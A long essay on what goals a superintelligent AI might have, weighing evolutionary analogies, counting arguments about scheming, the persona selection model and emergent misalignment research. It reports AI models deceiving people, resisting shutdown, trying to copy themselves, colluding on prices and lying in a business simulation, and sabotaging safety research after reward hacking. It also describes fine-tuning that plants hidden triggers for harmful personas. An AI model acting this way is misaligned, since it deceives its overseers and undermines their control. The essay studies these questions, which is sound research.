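Their main evidence for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's genes to spread, so in a loose sense it trained people to reproduce, but people ended up wanting other things. To make people want nutritious food, genes would have had to build in an idea of nutrition and connect it to what people like. Connecting the taste of sugar to pleasure was much simpler, and with the foods available at the time it led to a similar diet. Then people invented sweets, and now the tastiest foods are unhealthy. Someone who ate nothing else would find it harder to have children. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described this as a small difference in the training environment that became a big one after a technological upgrade.

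Similarly, wanting sex reliably led to children until contraception let people have sex without having children, which a great many people chose to do. Sperm banks may be an even better example. They offer men the chance to have hundreds of children, but hardly any men try to donate.

Yudkowsky and Soares also asked more than 1,500 people in an online poll whether they would pay a superbeing one dollar to give one of their chromosomes to each of a million children born next year. A child normally inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 43,000 children. (The supplement divides the million by 46 instead and gets 21,739.) About 49% refused. When the price was $10,000, a small fraction of the cost of raising one child, only 30% accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are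 not typical and some may have refused because the question called the superbeing "shady".

Sugar and flattery are weak examples of alien goals, though, because sweet food still contains the energy that made a taste for it useful, and flattery answers a real human wish for approval. If an AI's goals were related to its developers' intentions as ice cream is related to nutrition, it would have distorted human values. Alien values would require a much weaker connection. Sucralose is a better example because it tastes sweet but provides almost none of the energy that made a taste for sweetness useful. A superintelligence might find similar substitutes that satisfy each of its drives without serving the drive's original purpose. If it has dozens of drives, most of them proxies for other proxies, whatever best satisfies the mixture might contain nothing a person would recognise.

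Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a tangle of drives rather than the single goal of a paperclip maximiser, and they think nobody could guess in advance which arrangement of matter those drives would favour. Someone with a loose standard for what counts as a human goal might still call these drives distorted human values. That would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares much, since they think values that are nearly right can also lead to a worthless future.

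In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training will accidentally produce love and friendship in AIs, as evolution did in humans. They argue that the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of often repetitive information and has to build a whole brain, had no room for complete instructions on faking friendship. Making people real friends was a simple way for genes to make them look like good ones. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every number in the network directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns. A model can therefore learn to look friendly in many situations without being a friend. Human-like kindness is not the norm even among evolved animals; lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

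This may well be right about friendship, but it weakens the main analogy. If gradient descent works so differently from natural selection that it wouldn't produce friendship, it may not produce anything like a sweet tooth either.

### The actress and the monkeys

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a language model can learn to predict human writing without acquiring human values. They compare it to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She has to know them as individuals, but she doesn't have to drink. Getting drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober. People often predict anger in others by feeling a little angry themselves, which works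 because human brains are so alike. A network has no human brain to use as a template. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a model trained only on the kindest things people have ever said would just be performing kindness.

They accept that human text makes human concepts more likely to play some part in an AI's goals. In a supplement about training on human data, they compare this with a million monkeys at typewriters, who won't produce the collected works of Shakespeare. Asking only for the first act of *Hamlet*, and correcting each typing error to the nearest real word, makes the monkeys' chances vastly better but still astronomically small. Similarly, an AI that knows the word "kindness" may have a drive loosely connected to kindness, but it is much less likely to care about kindness in the way people mean it.

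The monkey analogy illustrates this position but doesn't support it. A large improvement leaves the odds tiny only if they were small enough to begin with, and nobody has measured the odds for AI. The actress analogy is a better argument, because an actress can predict people without sharing their motives. But an actress has wants of her own before she takes a part, whereas a network starts as random numbers and must get any wants from the same training that teaches it the roles. Developers then repeatedly reward it for playing one character, the assistant, which differs from predicting everyone in a bar. Experiments on personas can test whether that character's concerns become the model's own.

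The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts the comparison with evolution for a related reason. Natural selection could not have made people want genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a 2025 essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith points out that language models have concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early in their development. Having a concept doesn't make a model care about it, but training can more easily build a motive around a concept the model already has. He also thinks pessimists treat the evidence unevenly. If a chatbot's strange outbursts show that alignment is hard, long stretches without them should count as evidence that it is easier.

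Carlsmith nonetheless finds it plausible that models have quite alien motives, and disagrees more about what follows from that. In a December 2025 talk, he compared AIs with image classifiers, which can mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus. No person would make that mistake, but the classifiers are still useful because the strange cases are not the ones that matter in practice. An AI could likewise have odd motives and still follow instructions safely whenever it had a chance to do harm. This argument is reassuring about AIs that remain under human control, the kind he wants developers to build. It applies much less to an AI that already rules the world, since hardly anything such an AI faced would resemble its training.

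### Breeding instead of evolution

Other critics say that the analogy with evolution uses the wrong kind of selection. Nobody guided natural selection, whereas developers choose the training text, the tasks and the scores, much as breeders choose which animals to breed and where to raise them. People turned wolves into dogs over thousands of years, and the dogs turned out rather well by their breeders' standards. They have strong hormonal responses to human faces and are calmer than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Dogs don't try to maximise their number of descendants, but nobody bred them to do that.

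Developers also have advantages over breeders. A breeder must wait for a useful variation to appear and can only choose between whole animals, whereas gradient descent adjusts each part of a network after every batch of examples. Developers can also put a model in thousands of invented situations, including some that tempt it to misbehave, and can partly see what is going on inside it.

But no breeder has ever given a dog much power. People's evolved cravings led them astray when they gained new options, and a superintelligence would gain far more options than people ever have. Developers could test for this by staging a fake opportunity to take over the world, but a clever enough model might detect that it was fake. What a superintelligent dog would want is also hard to predict. It might replace people with perfect owners who were more loving and playful than any human. This would be terrible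 for the people it replaced, but far less alien than filling the world with paperclips.

Defenders of the book add that evolution shows only that the link between training and wants is complicated. They say the book's pessimism also depends on the claims that some complications are hard to notice, that some appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built a successor, and that developers would struggle to fix them. This is a fair reading, but evolution offers little support for those further claims. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the EA Forum, argues that the book barely justifies the step from ice cream to AI. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. The breeding analogy gives developers some reason to expect the behaviour they select for in conditions they can test, but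 it is no better a guide than the evolution analogy once an AI has options that no one could test.

### Counting the goals

The barn and squirrel examples rest on a counting argument. Many goals would lead to good behaviour in training, but the developers intended only one or a few of them, so training will probably produce one of the others. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a version of this argument about "schemers", AIs that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To do well, a model that isn't scheming has to want gold coins, high scores or something closely connected with them. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness, because collecting coins now and taking power later may serve any of these goals. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training.

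Carlsmith does not think the large number of possible schemer goals alone shows that training will probably produce a schemer. People build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one. Even if there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, 100 training steps would be enough to cancel that advantage if each step can cut the possibilities in half, and a very large training run has many more steps. He also gives the example of guessing where Bob had dinner. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant if he prefers Mexican food.

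Carlsmith finds a looser argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves significant weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation and was trained in the ordinary way.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that only memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones, so there are far more ways to memorise than to learn. By the same reasoning, networks should nearly always memorise. Belrose and Pope cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though more than 10^430,000,000 functions get those 992 right and almost all of them fail on the rest.

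Networks can fail in this way. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that were almost perfect on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Although many such networks exist, ordinary training produced one that got 98.5% of new examples right. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw from all the networks that fit the data, and they put the probability that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

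They also question whether an AI has a goal beyond its behaviour. A frog that snaps at a fly is also snapping at a small black dot, and they see no fact about which one it is after. They think a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters in practice. But a system that took over the world would soon meet situations nobody had thought likely.

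In the comments on their essay, several readers defended a more careful count. Simple rules correspond to more settings of a network's numbers than complicated ones do, so a count that weights each rule by its number of settings predicts that networks will learn to add. The parody therefore defeats only a count that weights all rules equally. One of these readers, Steven Byrnes, argued that the weighted count still favours unintended goals, because a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. He added that an AI clever enough to scheme will give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so its answers can't show which goal it has. In the addition case, by contrast, a network that has only memorised answers will fail on the first new problem.

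Another reader answered by citing an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. When the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, the network learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to teach the network to look for it, although an astronomical number of peculiar rules would also have fitted those episodes. Byrnes replies that a game-playing network can't scheme, so its success reveals little about AIs that can.

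*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) continued the dispute by comparing goals with the chords of a circle. If an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, the probability that a random chord is longer than the triangle's sides depends on how you pick the chord. It is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Similarly, a "random goal" has no definite meaning until you say how you are picking it.

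A commenter objected that under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, friendly goals would make up a tiny share of them. The essay's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard for selection to produce legs. Nobody yet knows whether concern for people is as easy to select for in an AI as legs are in animals.

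### An example with 100 goals

Suppose 100 goals fit everything an AI did in training, and the developers intended one of them. If all 100 are equally likely, the AI has the intended goal with a probability of 1%. If learning makes the intended goal 50 times as likely as each of its 99 rivals, the probability rises to 50/(50 + 99), or about 34%. For even odds, learning would have to make it 99 times as likely as each rival.

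| How strongly learning favours the intended goal over each rival | Probability with 99 rivals | Probability with 9,999 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50 to 1 | 34% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99% | 50% |

Yudkowsky and Soares in effect expect human values to have so many rivals that no realistic advantage could make up for it, while Belrose and Pope think the advantage will be large enough that the number of rivals hardly matters.

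Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that you don't get the goal you train for but wrong that you get an alien one. Suppose that 30 of the 99 rivals come from human concerns, such as a wish for approval, and that learning gives each of them 10 times the weight of each of the other 69, because the model already has the concepts they need. The intended goal keeps its weight of 50, while the human-derived rivals have a combined weight of 300 and the alien ones 69. The probabilities are then about 12% for the intended goal, 72% for some other human-derived goal and 16% for an alien one. If all 100 goals had equal weight, the probabilities would be 1%, 30% and 69%.

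To replace these invented weights with real ones, researchers would first have to decide what counts as one goal. "Wanting approval" could be a single goal, or a thousand goals for approval from different people in different forms. Researchers would also need to know how many settings of the network produce each goal, and how easily training reaches those settings from where pre-training stops. A model that already has a concept of honesty may need only a small change to start caring about it, but might need an even smaller change to develop an urge to please.

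Training episodes in which the goals lead to different behaviour also matter, as the coin experiment shows. If raters mark down flattering answers that don't help, the wish for approval becomes less likely relative to the wish to help. If the flattery fools them, it becomes more likely, because seeking approval then earns higher scores. These episodes stop being informative if a model knows it is in training and hides its goals.

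Researchers could measure some of this by training many small networks from different random starting points and counting how many pursue each goal in situations where the goals require different actions. If 34 out of 100 pursued the intended goal, that would match the 50-to-1 case. But the result would apply only to networks of that kind, with the options they had in the test. Some goals might lead to the same behaviour until the AI controls the world, and nobody can safely test that situation.

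## The case for human-derived values

A language model learns to predict human writing before anyone rewards it for being helpful. If those rewards mostly strengthen or weaken what the model has already learned, its goals will probably come from people too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, give the most detailed version of this argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit the underlying idea to many earlier writers.

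### A character learned from human writing

To continue a story well, a network has to keep track of what its characters want. Marks and colleagues gave the pre-trained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job, and in the network's continuation he writes her a lukewarm reference. The network could hardly produce that ending without some model of David's ambitions and of what Linda doesn't know. It also models politicians, forum users, fictional robots and anyone else whose words it has to predict.

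According to the persona selection model, the helpful assistant is one more character that the network simulates, and it remains one after post-training (the stages after pre-training, including reinforcement learning) adjusts its personality, preferences and goals. It may be confused to ask what the network wants, but we can sensibly ask what the assistant wants, just as we can ask what Hamlet wants.

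The model explains some behaviour that nobody had a reason to train. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie and would deliver the goods in person. We would expect these mistakes from a network that builds its assistant out of human characters.

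Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces whichever motive is easiest to reach, and they expect this to be an odd urge. If Marks and colleagues are right, the easiest motives to reach are those of characters the network can already play. In the example with 100 goals, a human-derived goal would then be far more likely than if all 100 were equally likely.

### What insecure code implies about its author

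One testable prediction of the persona selection model is that training a network to give a certain answer also makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, so narrow training can change its behaviour in every context.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. In about 6,000 examples, the assistant answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The models then began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

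Marks and colleagues compare such training to weighing evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a network starts out 98% confident that the assistant is competent and well-meaning, and gives 1% each to a careless and a malicious assistant. With invented figures for how often each would add a security hole unasked, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Character | Chance of adding a hole unasked | Before training | After one example | After two examples |
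|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 1% | 98% | 58% | 3% |
| Careless | 20% | 1% | 12% | 13% |
| Malicious | 50% | 1% | 30% | 83% |

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, all three characters would write it. The example then gives almost no evidence of which character is speaking, so the percentages barely change. Betley and colleagues tested this by keeping the same insecure code but changing the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

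Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a similar result. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the developers asked for the cheating during training, these other behaviors went away. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

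Real training changes a model much less decisively than Bayes' rule would predict. After 6,000 examples, the calculation would leave no doubt that the assistant was malicious, but *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the reported rate of misaligned answers at roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues got 20% on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only an update on evidence.

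The result for requested code can depend on how the test questions are worded. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, with a remark about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

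They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, both models seemed well behaved on the standard questions. But when the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. A model can apparently learn to be one character in most situations and a very different one in others. This still fits the idea that training selects characters, but the character people see in tests may not be the only one.

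### Characters inside the network

If fine-tuning selects a character that already exists, researchers should be able to find that character in the network before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. He gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the network's internal activity had to come from the description. He repeated this for four unrelated topics and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions, with 657 times the overlap expected by chance.

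Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while blocking those directions. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. When he instead strengthened the directions in a model that had never seen the bad data, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

This is good evidence that a general "reckless speaker" exists in the model before the bad training starts, but weaker evidence about where that speaker came from, because the model had already been through post-training. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it had less to generalise. And in Nadaf's own runs with insecure code, requesting the code did not help. Models gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time when the code was requested, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% when it was not. Whether such requests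 help may depend on the size of the model or the method of fine-tuning.

Other studies offer some evidence about where a model's traits come from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pre-training and can still steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotional content is as easy to detect in the internal activity of pre-trained models as in that of models trained further. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o in which the internal feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

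But researchers recognise human concepts most easily, so they may be overlooking strange ones, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that post-training creates some new features, although these made up less than 1% of features in one study.

### The secret paperclip goal

Marks and colleagues also tried to get a hidden goal out of Claude Opus 4. They asked how it differed from other AI assistants and began its private reasoning for it with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, leaving the goal for the model to fill in. The model wrote "making paperclips", then planned not to mention paperclips and gave a harmless answer to the question.

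The prompt presupposed a secret goal, so the answer is hardly evidence that Claude had one. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. They think the network represented the assistant as an AI and produced a secret that such a character might have, drawing on what people have written about AI. They add that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world and maximise paperclip production.

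An AI could learn an alien goal from human writing. Bostrom chose the paperclip maximizer as a deliberately arbitrary example, but people have written about it for two decades, and a network can learn it as a character.

To try to give models better characters to imitate, Marks and colleagues recommend that developers add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour in pre-training made the assistant behave better, and more descriptions of bad behaviour made it behave worse. But a model trained on a good character can also adopt a bad version of that character. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that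 film's murderous Terminator instead.

### Who is playing the assistant?

The network that plays a kind character might have goals of its own. People who worry about this often picture the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, with the friendly assistant as its mask. In this picture, the shoggoth plays along for reasons we can't understand and could take the mask off in an extreme situation. On the opposite view, the network is more like an operating system that runs the character as a simulation and has no goals of its own.

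Marks and colleagues don't know which picture is closer to the truth. They observe, as evidence against the shoggoth, that a trained model mostly behaves like a plain text predictor when it isn't in a conversation. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, which doesn't look like the behavior of a creature pursuing a plan.

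Another experiment counts against the pure operating system view. The researchers wrote a message in a user's voice telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its task. Heads meant solving an easy probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, while the pre-trained network usually gave about even odds in such tests. The assistant's preferences had evidently affected text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

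People who believe in the shoggoth can take this as a sign that the network has wants. If it does, the wants it showed were the assistant's own, and wanting to avoid mass poisoning is very human. A shoggoth that had come to share the values of its mask would be much less alarming than one with alien values, but a shoggoth that hid its real aims could produce the same result.

A model could also have a simpler mechanism that only chooses which character to play. If developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation, it might learn to switch to whichever personality holds a particular user's attention, even though none of those personalities cares about attention. Understanding every character would not reveal this goal, but anyone who knew what the developers had rewarded could probably guess it.

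Goal-directed behaviour does not have to come from human characters. Networks that started from random numbers and saw no human games have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. The more reinforcement learning a language model gets, the more room there is for motives that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they find it plausible that it will. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is already incomplete and that relying on it to make a superintelligence safe is risky. That seems right for an intelligence explosion, since most of the training would still lie ahead.

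### Understanding a value without holding it

Carlsmith points out that models may learn concepts such as honesty before their motives form, but he also recalls a slogan from older debates about AI, "the genie knows but doesn't care". An AI may understand what people meant by a request and still do only what they literally said.

Personas sharpen this objection. A network that can play an honest doctor can also play a con artist, and it needs to understand honesty for both. Pre-training therefore teaches it the values of everyone it has read about without making it hold any of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which tests methods for building a desired character into a model from the start of pre-training, reports a result that fits this. At the end of pre-training, the model chose answers in line with the desired values 52.1% of the time, against 49.3% for an ordinary model,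 a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training had brought the character out.

Carlsmith also looks at the goals AIs have pursued when they misbehaved. By late 2025, researchers had caught models deceiving people, trying to copy themselves elsewhere and resisting shutdown. The models mostly did so for recognisable goals, such as being helpful, preventing harm or finishing the task. In some cases they may have pursued power or survival for its own sake. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI went rogue for a strange, long-term goal of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares expect, though he found some of the models' written reasoning rather creepy.

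### An intelligence with no drives of its own

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further than Marks or Carlsmith in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models and that nobody needs to fear a paperclip maximiser.

He starts by explaining why living things have goals. An organism dies unless it keeps taking in food and repairing itself, and natural selection has given it drives to do both. Competition for food and mates also explains why people want power. A language model has no such history, and if its electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore it. Its goals come from users, and developers select it for pleasing users, which makes it more likely to flatter people than to overthrow them.

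His second argument is that a model can't separate knowledge from values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more options than a chessboard. Any practical intelligence must therefore ignore nearly everything except what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks that values do this filtering. Language models have learned their values from human text. If someone asked a model for the most productive paperclip factory imaginable, he argues, it would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because no sensible plan in its training text contains such a step. He allows one possible exception, the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment, and the completion that Marks and colleagues obtained suggests that he was right to allow it.

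The argument about relevance doesn't establish that an AI would have human values. Chess programs that learned without human games also avoid searching 4 × 10^88 possibilities, because they learn which moves are likely to lead to a win. An AI with the goal of making paperclips could likewise learn what is relevant to that goal. Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that a single-minded AI would be too inflexible for the real world. That may be true of a crude optimiser, but a very capable AI could keep all the flexible skills it had learned from people and use them for a goal that people don't share.

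An AI also doesn't need a drive of its own to do harm. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to run a business for maximum profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations, both plausible steps towards the goal it was given. Heylighen accepts that models may choose unethical means, and he expects better safeguards to prevent this. If he is right that all of an AI's goals come from its users, a dominant AI would have human-derived goals by default, but they could be the goals of whoever gave it instructions.

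### Descendants and copies

Hanson, who doubted that a single AI would dominate, also rejects comparing AIs to aliens. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a creature and its successors, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says people are now passing on love, laughter, art, law and democracy to AIs, which will pass them on to the AIs they help to build.

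In a later blog essay, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means this literally. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. A novel that inspires similar novels has descendants. A pebble that you kick into other pebbles technically has them too, but those pebbles soon stop rolling and share almost nothing with you. Readers objected that few biologists use the word so broadly, and that an AI's brain and body work nothing like ours.

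Hanson's pebbles show why we can't tell what an AI would value just from its descent from humans. A paperclip maximiser would descend from humans as much as an AI that loved music would, but only the music-loving AI would have inherited something humans care about. The part of Hanson's argument that matters is his claim that AIs are taking on nearly all of human culture, and the genie objection applies to that claim again.

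Hanson also says that inheritance is unreliable among humans. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he writes that parents have always tried to imprint their values on their children, "with modest success". He takes this as a reason to treat AIs as one more generation that will differ from the last. Carlsmith sets out the accusation behind this in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*: people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or make the future worthless, and if neither belief is true, the extra fear is just favouritism towards their own group. Hanson and his opponents disagree about whether these beliefs are true. Unlike AIs, human children grow up with human brains and roughly their parents' abilities, and no generation has been able to take over the world from everyone else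 in a few months.

An AI would be closest to humans if it were a copy of a human brain. Long before language models, philosophers and futurists discussed scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Bostrom listed this method, called emulation, as one way for an AI to inherit human motives. Those motives would have human faults, but at least people know those faults well.

Even an exact emulation of a human brain might not keep that person's values for long. An emulation that wants to survive may come to care more about other emulations than about people with bodies, and engineers could alter its preferences or make a million copies of one unusual person. Hanson writes in his reply that Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed wary even of cell-by-cell emulations. An emulation that came to rule the world would start with the values of a single human being.

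Language models have become very capable before anyone has emulated a human brain. Pre-training uses what people wrote rather than their brains, so it can capture the reasons people give for their actions far more easily than feelings they never put into words.

### The human record includes cruelty

Heylighen assumes that authors usually write what their readers find morally acceptable, which would make criminal plans rare in the training text and unethical continuations improbable. His example is a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is", which a model will almost certainly complete with a condemnation. But people have also written crime novels, war propaganda and the speeches of dictators, and a good predictor has to learn from all of it. Even if condemnation is much more common, the model has also learned to imitate cruel characters, and the experiments with insecure code show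 how little it can take to make it do so.

Betley and colleagues showed this by training GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner), together with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. Afterwards, the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a question asked for that format, it often acted as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues tested such models with the format, they gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time. None of the training examples contained cruelty, and the 90 gave only biographical details about a man the network had already learned about.

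Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AIs to arise from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia, megalomania and resentment. They regard this as good news because researchers know what to look for and have many human examples for comparison. That would be less reassuring after a takeover, since many rulers in history have had those traits. An AI's kind character might also be a poor guide to how it would rule. The network can learn from millions of real people how to be a considerate colleague or a patient teacher. But no one has ever had permanent control over everyone else, so for that role it would have only kings, dictators and fiction to draw on.

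## The case for distorted human values

An AI could take its goal from people and still build a world that most of them would reject. Someone might pick one human ideal, such as happiness, reduce it to something a machine can measure, and have the AI pursue it without limit. Or a few people might use AI to impose their own wishes on everyone else. In either case, the AI could be doing almost exactly what somebody asked, so neither future depends on the strange urges that Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce.

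### The dispute over smiling faces

The microscopic smiles in Yudkowsky's 2008 example come from a long argument with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In a 2001 article, Hibbard proposed machines whose basic emotion would be love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the results of this learning into more intelligent machines as their values. These machines would learn to predict what makes people happy and would want to bring it about.

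Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a euphoric drug would satisfy Hibbard's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" (quoted in Hibbard 2003, an email with the subject line *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). The AI would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) complained by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognises human expressions better than people do, which tiny pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

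Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the outcome looks stupid only to someone thinking of what the programmers wanted. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it isn't handed the code to inspect and return if there is a mistake. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody can mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the vast number of tiny smiles far outweighs the programmers' frowns.

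He developed this reply in the essay *Magical Categories*, which distinguishes telling two things apart from deciding whether both belong to a category. Any decent AI can tell a molecular smiley from a human face, but it must also decide whether the smiley counts as a smile. Someone sorting artworks would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. The training examples alone can't determine the answer in such cases, because here too an enormous number of rules fit all the examples. Even for black-and-white images 256 pixels on each side, there are 2^(2^65,536) possible ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else.

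Yudkowsky also thought a perfect smile detector would not help. An AI whose only goal was real smiles on real human faces could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies. By 2004 Hibbard had changed the design so that the AI would keep updating its idea of human happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference and expected this AI to mass-produce whatever took the fewest resources to make while still resembling, by the AI's own standards, a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

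One reader of *Magical Categories* pointed out that an AI wanting as many smiles as possible would get far fewer by pleasing its programmers than it could manufacture later. It would therefore have a reason to scheme.

Hibbard was right that AI could learn to recognize human happiness. Present models can explain why a microscopic smiley is not a happy person. They learned this despite the huge number of possible categories, just as a network can learn to add despite the huge number of possible functions. Yudkowsky's point about the AI's target has held up better, because an AI can understand a value without holding it. An AI that wants a high reading from a smile detector would use its understanding to find easier ways to produce smiles. Hibbard's design is open to this problem because it makes the detector's output the AI's final value. An AI that came to value happiness itself would not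 make mannequins, though it might do other things that people would hate.

### A moral theory for a literal-minded genie

Philosophers have spent centuries trying to state what is valuable, so a developer might give the AI a moral theory instead of a smile detector. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tested several theories in a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent theory anyone tells it.

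The term "Golem Genie" for a dominant AI comes from the golem, a creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. In one story, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. Such an AI can reach its goals by methods nobody expects, and it lacks the common sense to fill the gaps in its instructions.

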